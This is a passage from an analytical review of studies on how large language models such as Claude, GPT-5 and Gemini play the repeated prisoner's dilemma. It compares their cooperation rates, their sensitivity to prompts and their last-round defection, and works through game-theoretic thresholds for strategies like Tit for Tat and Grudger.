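The evidence on changing partners is weaker. If your partner changes between rounds, the person you exploit now can't retaliate later, so there is less reason to cooperate. On average, people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing ones. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, Qwen's stayed at 100, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50. But the researchers also removed the record of the partner's earlier moves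 in the changing-partner condition, so Phi may have cooperated more because it no longer saw the defections. Each of the models' figures also appears to come from a single match of 100 rounds.

The October audit contains a hint that models respond to small differences in how a prompt presents the opponent. Replacing the paragraph persona with the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by only 1 percentage point against its own copy, but by an average of 59 percentage points against four fixed strategies. Ye and colleagues report that the table version earned 2.00 points a round more than the paragraph version against Always Cooperate. This is the largest possible difference, so the table version must have defected in practically every round, including the first. Against its own copy, it cooperated in about 97 percent of rounds, so it usually cooperated in the first round.

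A model has no experience of the other player before the first move, so the prompts for the two kinds of match must have differed in some way that mattered. The published layouts for the match history label a fixed strategy "Opponent" and another model "Other agent". Competitive language might encourage defection, but the researchers didn't test this separately.

### Is there a default without a particular prompt?

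One could conclude that a model has no default strategy, only a different one for each prompt. The persona formats are the best evidence for this, because two models went from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating when the same four phrases appeared in a table instead of a list. If such changes are common, a strategy measured with one prompt is a poor guide to how the model would play with another, even one that means the same.

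Alternatively, each model may respond to prompts in a stable way, so that one could predict its strategy from the goal it receives. Pal and colleagues' results fit this better. The four competitive sentences never made a model more cooperative in any of the five situations, and the four cooperative sentences made only Llama less cooperative, in some of the situations. The models also differed consistently. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation when told to maximise points or think about winning, while the other three did not. This stability helps predict the effect of a new goal, but it wouldn't have predicted the effect of a table.

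Part of the baseline strategy seems to persist when the prompt includes a sentence that sets no clear goal. With "Play like a pro", all five models still usually opened with cooperation, always continued it after mutual cooperation, and always defected after being exploited. Their replies after their own defections were less stable. When the opponent had cooperated, Claude's count fell from 50 to 5 and Llama's from 49 to 0. A model can therefore be nice and retaliatory under both prompts even if its strategy goes by a different name under each.

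One vague sentence is a limited test. A better test would be to reword the rules many times, without adding a goal, and ask the model for all five replies each time. Akata and colleagues took a step toward this by changing the labels and currency in GPT-4's prompts, which left its play much the same.

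## Do defaults differ between developers and between model versions?

Models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in games that test coordination or strategic reasoning. The data support the claim that Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than the other models tested, but not Affonso's broader conclusion that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does.

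### What the cooperation rates measure

Affonso gave the models the rules and the record of all earlier rounds, then asked them to choose a move. The moves were labelled with neutral letters and there was no system prompt, so the setup comes close to testing a default disposition. But Affonso also told the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, which gives them a reason to defect at the end.

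The rates are averages over ten "cooperation games", although Affonso labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates in the first figure. Four of the games are prisoner's dilemmas. In three others, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The last three are about harvesting a common resource, ordering an expensive meal when the bill is split, and going to a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded. Cooperation is hard to define in the bar game, because staying at home is the better choice for a player when the bar is full.

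Two of the four prisoner's dilemmas are nonstandard, because they raise T to 6 and 7 while keeping R at 3 and S at 0. In those games, players who take turns exploiting each other earn at least as much as players who always cooperate, so a model that defects half the time may be playing well. Affonso's tables don't give separate rates for the standard version, although he has published the raw data.

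The first figure also gives Gemini 3 Pro a rate of 56.8 percent, which is the rate for Gemini 3 Flash. The text and the full table give 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The error doesn't affect any conclusion.

### How much of the difference comes from the opponents?

Sixteen of the 25 models, mostly smaller ones, played each other, their own copies and a set of fixed strategies, with five games for each pairing. The other nine, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only the fixed strategies, with one game for each pairing. The prisoner's dilemma games used 13 fixed strategies, including Tit for Tat, Grudger, Always Cooperate and Always Defect.

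A model that reciprocates will cooperate less if its opponents do. Let s be the share of rounds that follow a cooperative move by the opponent, a the model's cooperation rate after such a move, and b its rate after a defection. From round 2 onwards, its overall rate is

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Claude Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated 72 percent of the time. Opus cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after one defected, which gives an overall cooperation rate of 68 percent. Opponents of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, cooperated 50 percent of the time. Haiku cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after cooperation and 5.1 percent after defection, which gives 37 percent overall. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, its rate would have been 51 percent. On this calculation, the opponents' moves account for 14 of the 31 points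 between the two models. If Opus's opponents had cooperated only as often as Haiku's did, its rate would have been 20 points lower.

This probably overstates the effect of the test design, because a model also influences its opponents. Tit for Tat, for example, cooperates more with a player who cooperates more. Differences in opponents also can't explain the extremes, since GPT-5 Nano would have cooperated only 2 percent of the time with Opus's opponents.

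### Which strategies do the models resemble?

Affonso used the rates after cooperation and after defection to sort the models into types. The main text describes four types, and the supplement adds "moderate" and "weak" reciprocators for eight models in between.

| Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Affonso's type | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator | Tit for Tat |
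| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | Strict reciprocator | Tit for Tat |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator | Tit for Tat or Grudger |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder | Grudger or Tit for Tat |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder | Grudger or Tit for Tat |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector | Always Defect |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator | None |

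The line between the first two types doesn't separate Tit for Tat from Grudger. Affonso requires both types to cooperate more than 60 percent of the time after the opponent cooperates. A strict reciprocator then cooperates less than 10 percent of the time after a defection, and a grudge-holder less than 3 percent. But Tit for Tat never cooperates after a defection, so a perfect Tit for Tat player would count as a grudge-holder. (GPT-4.1 also meets the grudge-holder threshold, although Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.)

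The rate after cooperation is more informative. Against the 13 fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, Tit for Tat would always cooperate after the opponent cooperated. Grudger would do so only about 80 percent of the time, because it keeps punishing opponents that have returned to cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92.8 percent of the time, which looks more like Tit for Tat. It is clearly not a Forgiver, which would cooperate after nearly half of an unconditional defector's moves.

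Gemini 3 Pro is harder to classify because it always defects in the last round. With the same last-round defection, Tit for Tat's rate of cooperating after an opponent cooperates would fall to about 89 percent, and Grudger's to about 72 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is between them, at 77.5 percent. Telling which strategy it follows would require looking at its moves right after an opponent that had defected returns to cooperating.

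Llama 3.3 70B does not resemble any standard strategy. Its play is much closer to defecting about four times in five regardless of what happens than to Reverse Tit for Tat, which always plays the opposite of the opponent's last move.

The result for Llama is also puzzling because the same version always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation when Pal and colleagues tested it. Affonso announced the end of the game, showed a longer history and used a higher temperature, any of which might have affected the result. Judging by his supplement, the letter standing for cooperation may also have changed from one round to the next. If it did, a model that copied its opponent's last letter would sometimes make the opposite move. The two experiments differ more than most developers do.

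### What changes from one version to the next?

Affonso reports that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models and rose across generations of Google's. His OpenAI sequence mixes "Mini" and "Nano" models, which differ in size, so the table below compares only models of the same product size.

| Series | Cooperation rate, older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1% → GPT-5: 1.5% |
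| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3% → GPT-4.1: 38.5% → GPT-5: 6.3% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1: 53.7% → GPT-5.3: 23.0% → GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% → 2.5: 28.5% → 3: 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2% → 3.1: 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5: 69.0% → 4.6: 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5: 70.4% → 4.6: 71.5% |

The fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models and the rise among Google's Flash models are both reliable, because all the models in each series took the same test against the same kinds of opponents. The larger models don't follow the same trends. Cooperation dropped and then recovered in OpenAI's larger models, and it fell between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The 95 percent confidence intervals for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 don't overlap, and neither do those for the two Gemini Pro models, despite the small number of games.

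GPT-4o Mini defected in about half of all rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 94 percent, or 1.9 times as often. Affonso incorrectly warns that a company replacing the first with the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That figure comes from comparing cooperation rates, since GPT-4o Mini cooperated 33 times as often as GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model.

Larger models seem to cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 38.5 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1 percent, against the same kinds of opponents. In a separate round robin of about 10,000 repeated games among more than 100 models, larger models in a series were also less inclined to defect than smaller ones. Every model in a round robin meets almost the same opponents, so differences in opponents are unlikely to explain this result. However, each pair of models played only about two games,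 and developers rarely publish the size of their commercial models.

Reasoning at length before answering made little difference to how often models cooperated in Affonso's study. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without it and 26.5 percent with it.

### Is the developer the main predictor?

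Affonso cites a table of averages for each developer to support this claim, but the table contains no comparison with model size or generation. His 25 published rates allow a rough check. If each model counts as one observation, the developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in cooperation. But with seven developers and only 25 models, assigning the developers' names to the models at random would account for 25 percent on average.

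Splitting the models by which of the two tests they took accounts for 36 percent of the variation, whereas a random split would account for about 4 percent. The frontier models differed from the others in both size and the opponents they faced, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, this result makes the developer a doubtful choice as the main predictor.

Almost all of the developer effect comes from Anthropic's six entries. Without them, the developer accounts for 11 percent of the variance among the remaining entries, less than randomly assigned developer names would on average. OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 percent, and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 percent.

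Cooperation rates are easier to compare among models that took the same test. Among the nine frontier models, Anthropic's four had the highest rates. The lowest of the four was 69.0 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for the next-highest model, Gemini 3 Pro. Among the other sixteen, the two versions of Claude Haiku ranked fourth and fifth, behind Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. In this study, a high cooperation rate is therefore typical of Anthropic's larger models, but not of all its models.

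Affonso also measured whether the wording of each model's reasoning was closer to that of its developer's other models or to that of other developers' models, on a scale from −1 to 1. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, so they reason in a recognisably similar way. OpenAI's averaged −0.60, so their wording was closer to that of other developers' models than to each other's. Across all developers, the score was 0.001, which is practically no separation by developer.

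Small models from different developers also differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the cooperation rates of Falcon, Qwen and Gemma stayed above 87 percent, while Phi's was as low as 28 percent. But one short experiment can't establish that the developer causes the difference.

The prompt can also matter more than the developer. On average, Anthropic's models in Affonso's study cooperated about 31 points more than OpenAI's. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, changing only the format of the persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played its own copy, but by an average of 27 points against fixed strategies. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but smaller for DeepSeek V3.2. This dependence on the opponent is another reason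 to be cautious about pooling Affonso's two tests, since only one had models play each other.

Buscemi, Le and Han (2026) study how two other features of the prompt, its language and the size of the stakes, affect models' strategies. Affonso tested a single style of prompt, so his ranking of developers may not hold under others. He planned versions with cover stories, stated goals and personalities but did not run them at scale.

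### What do models do in the last round?

Some of Affonso's models always took advantage of the announced last round, when defection can't be punished, and others hardly changed their behaviour.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
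| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6's 57 percent cooperation rate in round 10 is an average over all its opponents, including those that had defected for nine rounds. It probably cooperated far more often than that with opponents that were still cooperating. Its rate was almost the same in round 9, so there is no sign that the end of the game made it defect more.

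Last-round behaviour doesn't differ consistently by developer either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation nearly halved in round 10, while its successor's didn't change. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved much like Google's two Pro models.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas, presented as investment games, against a scripted opponent that was either generous or extortionate. The payoffs were T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. Before the game, the models learned whether the opponent's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown, and after each round they saw a picture of its facial expression. There were ten games for each of the 18 combinations.

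The next table shows how many times each model cooperated in round 20 against generous opponents. Each cell covers 30 games.

| Opponent's reputation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 30 | 0 | 26 |
| Unknown | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Competitive | 30 | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round to take the extra points, and Claude never did. A generous opponent would lose 3 points to GPT-5.2 in that round and none to Claude. Gemini's choices depended on what it had been told about the opponent. When the opponent had a reputation for being competitive, they also depended on the opponent's expression. Affonso describes the whole Gemini 3 family as always defecting in the last round, but Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in that round in 55 of 90 games here, so its last-round defection depends on the situation.

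### Similar averages with different strategies

Over all rounds, the three newer models in this experiment cooperated at nearly equal rates. Claude cooperated 56.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4 percent and Gemini 52.3 percent. The largest difference between the developers was in the last round, and these overall rates do not show it.

Cooperation depended much more on the opponent's behavior than on which model was playing. The newer models cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous opponents and 18 percent with extortionate ones. The researchers also looked for the simple strategy that best fitted each model in each condition. The condition closest to a default was the one in which the opponent's reputation was unknown and its face stayed neutral. In that condition, Tit for Tat best fitted all three models against extortionate opponents, and Always Cooperate best fitted them against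 generous ones.

The generous opponent always rewards cooperation, so a Tit for Tat player would have no defections to copy, and the second label therefore doesn't mean that the models would tolerate exploitation. GPT-5.2 got this label even though it defected in the last round of every game, because the other 19 rounds outweighed that one.

The models also differed in how they responded to a competitive reputation. Against extortionate opponents, Claude and Gemini mostly fitted Always Defect, while GPT-5.2 usually fitted Tit for Tat. Against generous opponents, Claude typically defected at first and then switched to cooperation, while GPT-5.2 again fitted Tit for Tat. The model that cooperated most reliably in the last round was therefore not always the most likely to cooperate at the start.

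de Melo and colleagues ran the same games with three older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 56.8 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o cooperated 42.9 percent of the time, so OpenAI's rate rose by about 11 points to GPT-5.2. In Affonso's study, OpenAI's small models moved the other way. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers asked the newer models to explain every decision but ran the older ones mainly without explanations.

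Some of the change between versions may reflect a better understanding of the game. To test this, the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned a player more whatever the opponent did. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60 percent of the time, often because they were matching the opponent's moves. An older model's defection in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore come from misreading the payoffs rather than from a disposition to exploit.

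### What about the newest models?

Studies of individual choices now cover models up to about GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also compares newer models with their predecessors and reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But its models write a complete strategy before the game starts, which is a different task from choosing each move.

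*The Better Angels of Our Machines*, a personal project by MOVE 37, tested somewhat newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In it, 23 models played 17 games against each other. When told that a prisoner's dilemma would last 20 rounds, the models cooperated 92 percent of the time in round 1, 61 percent in round 19 and 16 percent in round 20. These figures pool all the models from a small number of matches, so they don't show whether the newer Claude models still cooperate to the end, though a 16 percent average is consistent with a few models doing so.

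As of October 2026, there appear to be no published results for GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5 in this game. They may play differently from the versions before them, given the 25-point gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

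## How do payoffs and the length of the game change the strategy?

In theory, players should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon or when the payoff for defecting is higher. The models tested so far follow this prediction only partly. Most play a one-round game differently from a game with several rounds, but some play the same way whether they should expect two rounds or a hundred. Judging how well a model adapts requires knowing when each strategy stops working.

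### When does a strategy deter a selfish opponent?

Suppose an opponent cares only about their own points. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, a point in the next round is worth δ points now, because that round may not be played, and a point two rounds ahead is worth δ². An opponent who always cooperates with a nice strategy gets R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). The strategy sustains cooperation if no other way of playing earns the opponent more.

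An opponent who defects against Grudger gets T once and can then do no better than P in every later round. The total is T + δP/(1 − δ), which is no more than R/(1 − δ) if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At the standard payoffs this is 2/4, or 1/2.

Against Tit for Tat, the opponent can also defect once, cooperate while Tit for Tat retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. This gains T − R immediately and loses R − S one round later, so the opponent gains nothing overall if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Deterring permanent defection again requires a δ of at least 1/2, so Tit for Tat deters both only if δ is at least 2/3. It is easier to exploit than Grudger because the opponent can end the punishment early.

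Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. An opponent can therefore defect twice, earning T and then P, and return to mutual cooperation. Compared with cooperating in both rounds, the opponent gains T − R in the first and loses R − P in the second. The strategy deters this only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which is 2/2, or 1, at the standard payoffs. A game that might end always has a δ below 1, so at these payoffs the strategy never fully deters a selfish opponent.

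Forgiver has the same weakness, since it also cooperates after mutual defection. Always Defect averages 3 points a round against Forgiver in an endless game, and (5 + δ)/(1 + δ) if the game continues after each round with probability δ. That average is only 3.1 points when δ is 0.9, but 3.7 when δ is 0.5.

| Strategy | Lowest continuation probability | Standard payoffs | Payoffs used by Anwar and Georgalos |
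|---|---|---|---|
| Grudger | (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Tit for Tat | The larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1 | 0.54 |
| Forgiver | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1 | 0.54 |

The last column uses payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, from an experiment in which the game continued with probability 0.8. At that probability, all four strategies would have deterred a selfish opponent. GPT-5.2 mostly played Tit for Tat, but it could have been as lenient as Forgiver and still deterred such an opponent.

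Generous Tit for Tat has to become less generous as games get shorter. Let q be its probability of cooperating after a defection, and δ the probability that the game continues after each round. The highest safe value of q is then 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). At the standard payoffs, this is 1/3 in an endless game, about 0.26 when δ is 0.9, and 1/6 when δ is 0.8. When δ is 2/3, it falls to zero, and the strategy becomes strict Tit for Tat.

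### Why two of the five baseline strategies remained equilibria

These thresholds explain why, of the five baseline strategies that Pal and colleagues measured, only GPT-4o's and Llama's remained equilibria at a stopping probability of 0.01, which is a continuation probability of 0.99. GPT-4o played Grudger, which needs a continuation probability of at least 0.5. By the same kind of calculation, the threshold for Llama's mixture of answers is between 0.88 and 0.9, and Pal and colleagues found that it was an equilibrium at 0.9 but not at 0.8. Claude and GPT-5 always cooperated after mutual defection, so their threshold is 1.

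Gemini's strategy failed for a different reason. It opened with defection in 9 of 50 answers, so two copies of it sometimes lose points while recovering from a bad start. An opponent that always opens with cooperation scores slightly better against Gemini than a copy of Gemini does (2.98 points a round versus 2.96). That opponent gains by cooperating more than Gemini does, so it is hardly exploiting Gemini.

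Claude's weakness depends on how many earlier rounds the prompt describes. When it described two, Claude defected again after one round of mutual defection and cooperated only after two in a row. Always Defect would then earn 5, 1, 1, repeating, for an average of 2.33 per round. This strategy would deter a selfish opponent whenever the continuation probability was at least 2/3, the same threshold as for Tit for Tat. Pal and colleagues also classed it as an equilibrium, but they checked only a practically endless game. The experiments on stopping probability and payoffs all used prompts with one earlier round, the condition in which Claude is most exploitable.

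### Telling the model when the game might end

To vary the expected length of the game, Pal and colleagues added a sentence saying that the interaction ends after each round with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, which correspond to 100, 10, 5 and 2 rounds on average. As in the baseline, they collected 50 answers in each of the five situations. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated. In the first round and after mutual cooperation, these models cooperated in at least 49 of 50 answers at every expected length.

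| Model and situation | No probability given | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, after DC | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after DD | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5, after DC | 27 | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-5, after DD | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after CD | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after DC | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after DD | 28 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

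Claude played Forgiver whatever the stopping probability. Llama changed from a forgiving strategy to Grudger when the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, but the value made no difference. A game that ends with probability 0.01 is about as long as "several rounds" could reasonably suggest, so Llama seems to have responded to the added sentence rather than the length of the game.

GPT-5 adapted in the direction that theory predicts, but only once the probability reached 0.5. At 0.01, it instead became more willing to make amends after exploiting the other player. Gemini also adapted, opening with cooperation in 49 answers at 0.01 and in fewer than half at 0.5.

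The exact figures for Gemini and GPT-4o are uncertain because two tables in the paper give different numbers. At a stopping probability of 0.01, GPT-4o cooperates after mutual defection 17 times out of 50 in one table and 41 in the other. The lower figure would put its strategy nearer to Grudger, and the higher one nearer to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. In both tables, GPT-4o sometimes cooperated after mutual defection when the prompt gave a stopping probability, though it never did in the baseline. In theory, a stopping probability should make such cooperation less likely, since a shorter game leaves less room for forgiveness. Neither table shows a steady trend as the probability rises.

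When the chance of another round is 0.5, only Grudger still sustains cooperation, and only just. An opponent who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and then 1 point per round for an average of one more round. That total of 6 is the same as they would get by cooperating. Llama's strategy was therefore still an equilibrium, but GPT-4o's was not, because any willingness to cooperate after mutual defection gives the defector more than 6 points on average.

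To measure how far the other strategies fell short, Pal and colleagues drew a million random memory-one opponents and counted how many earned more against a model's strategy than a copy of that strategy did. For Claude, the share was 2 percent at a stopping probability of 0.01, 22 percent at 0.1, 50 percent at 0.2 and 100 percent at 0.5. In a game that short, even an opponent that defects once against Forgiver and then apologizes comes out ahead on average, because it gains 2 points and then loses 3 with probability one half. GPT-5 adapted its strategy, but not enough to prevent its share from rising from 1.5 to 74 percent.

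Claude did respond to whether the game would continue at all. In another experiment, the prompt described a single round and said that there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected in all 50 answers, and Gemini cooperated in 8. Llama cooperated in all 50, although it had nothing to gain. Claude therefore always opened with cooperation when the game had an even chance of ending after each round, but never cooperated when the game was certain to end after one. A selfish player facing an opponent like Tit for Tat would switch to opening with defection sooner, once the chance of another round fell below 2/3.

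### Making defection more profitable

Pal and colleagues also changed the payoffs, using T = 10 + x, R = 10, P = x and S = 0. They tested every whole number x from 0 to 10. A player gains x points by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the other player does. At x = 0, a player's own move has no effect on their own points. At x = 10, mutual defection gives each player as many points as mutual cooperation, so there is no longer a dilemma.

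With these payoffs, Grudger and Tit for Tat both need a continuation probability of at least x/10, so they can sustain cooperation at any x below 10 if the game is long enough. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Forgiver need at least x/(10 − x), which reaches 1 at x = 5. The same limit follows from Always Defect's score against Forgiver, which alternates between 10 + x and x. Its average, 5 + x, exceeds the 10 points of mutual cooperation once x is above 5.

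At a stopping probability of 0.01 the limit is slightly lower, at about 4.97. The paper's results match both limits. Claude's Forgiver was an equilibrium up to x = 5 in an endless game and up to x = 4 when the game could stop. (The standard payoffs also put Forgiver exactly at its limit, so in this respect they resemble x = 5.)

The models differed most in how they replied to mutual defection:

| Times out of 50 that the model cooperated after DD | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 7 | x = 9 | x = 10 |
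|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 48 | 37 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 50 | 43 | 36 | 19 | 13 |

Claude again played Forgiver in every real dilemma and switched to Tit for Tat only at x = 10. At x = 9, Forgiver would average 4.5 points a round against an opponent who always defected, while the opponent would average 14. Claude could have averaged 9 by defecting as well.

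GPT-4o played Win-Stay, Lose-Shift at x = 0 and x = 1 and something very close to Grudger from x = 2 onwards. Switching from the first to the second as x rises is right, but GPT-4o switched earlier than it needed to, since Win-Stay, Lose-Shift would have been safe in a long game up to about x = 5. GPT-4o opened with cooperation in at least 48 answers at every x.

Gemini became suspicious as well as unforgiving, opening with cooperation 50 times at x = 3, 24 at x = 8 and 5 at x = 9. By then it cooperated later in the game only after mutual cooperation, so two copies could cooperate only if both opened with cooperation. The chance of this was about 23 percent at x = 8 and 1 percent at x = 9. Grudger would still have deterred a selfish opponent in a long game with these payoffs, so Gemini gave up a good deal of cooperation it could safely have had.

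GPT-5 became steadily less willing to cooperate after its own defections. Pal and colleagues say it approaches Always Defect when the cost of cooperating is very large, but this happened only at x = 10. At x = 9, it still opened with cooperation 48 times and always cooperated after mutual cooperation. At x = 10, it opened with cooperation 8 times and cooperated after mutual cooperation 19 times. But at x = 10 mutual defection gives the same payoff as mutual cooperation, so the drop doesn't show that a large enough temptation turns GPT-5 into a defector.

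Llama's answers are harder to interpret. After being exploited, it cooperated 13 times at x = 2, 30 times at x = 3, 5 times at x = 5 and 47 times at x = 10, although at x = 10 mutual cooperation was no better for the pair than mutual defection. It opened with cooperation in every answer at every x.

### GPT-3.5 and the value of cooperation

An older experiment varied both the reward and the expected length of the game. Two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates that hardly depended on either, according to Anwar and Georgalos's introduction. The experiment is an extension in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, a working paper by Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) that mainly studies Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from repeated trials which move works best in each situation.

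The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with three values of R and four continuation probabilities in the main design. The reward, R, makes a large difference. Grudger can sustain cooperation at R = 32 only if the continuation probability is at least 0.72, but at R = 48 a probability of 0.08 is enough.

Kasberger and colleagues also considered how risky it is to cooperate. The thresholds above assume that the opponent knows they are facing, say, Grudger. A player who doesn't know the opponent's strategy has to worry about meeting a defector. Suppose you think the opponent is equally likely to play Grudger or Always Defect. Grudger is then the better choice for you if

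δ > 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

Economists say cooperation is risk-dominant in this case. At the standard payoffs, this requires δ > 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 required for Grudger to deter a selfish opponent.

Like people, the Q-learning programs cooperated more when cooperation was risk-dominant. When both the reward and the continuation probability were low, the programs never cooperated, while people still cooperated occasionally. The programs' strategies also differed from people's. They played Tit for Tat, as people do, but hardly ever Grudger. Instead, they often learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift or an odd strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection.

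ChatGPT cooperated about as much as people did when rewards and continuation probabilities were medium. This doesn't by itself show that it plays like a person, because if people cooperate rarely at one end of a range and often at the other, a model that ignores the incentives can match them somewhere in the middle. ChatGPT learned from human writing rather than from playing this game for points, which may be why it did not respond to the incentives as the Q-learning programs did.

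GPT-4 was just as insensitive, but at the other extreme. As Pal and colleagues summarise the work of Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 defected in every round as soon as the prompt mentioned a termination probability, even a very small one. GPT-4o and the other newer models did not react like this. GPT-5 and Gemini also adjusted to the size of the probability, so the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't describe language models in general. (Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the termination probability too, in tournaments between models and fixed strategies.)

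### Ten rounds with a known end

To test whether models defect when they know which round is last, Pal and colleagues had their five models play ten-round games against each other and copies of themselves. The prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round number. GPT-5 defected in round 10 of each of its five games and cooperated in every other round. The other four models never defected.

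GPT-5 finished with 32 points against each of the other models, which got 27. When it played a copy of itself, both defected in round 10 and got 28 points each. When two of the other models played each other in the same game, they got 30 each.

Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models used backward induction, which would have led them to defect from round 1. But GPT-5 was not necessarily wrong to cooperate for longer. Against an opponent that cooperates until someone defects and then retaliates, defecting in round 9 as well as round 10 would have earned 30 points instead of 32. Defecting earlier helps only against an opponent that would also defect at the end, as GPT-5's copy did. Against that copy, defecting from round 9 onwards would have raised GPT-5's score from 28 to 30.

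The other models' behaviour is less consistent. The last round of a game with a known end offers the same choice as a game with only one round. Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 of their answers about the one-round game, yet always cooperated in round 10. This may be because the one-round prompt stated that there would be no further interaction, while the ten-round prompt left the model to work this out. The nine rounds of mutual cooperation listed in the ten-round prompt might also have made a tenth more likely. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and each pair played only one game. The 25 models Affonso tested also behaved very differently from one another in an announced last round, even when they came from the same developer.

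### The same game in different units

Every threshold in this section is a ratio of differences between payoffs, so multiplying all four payoffs by 10 leaves the thresholds unchanged. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this to test models against the prediction that such scaling would not change their behavior at all.

The researchers presented the game as a criminal interrogation in which each player should minimise their penalties. The penalties were 0 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. They multiplied these numbers by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and tested each one in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

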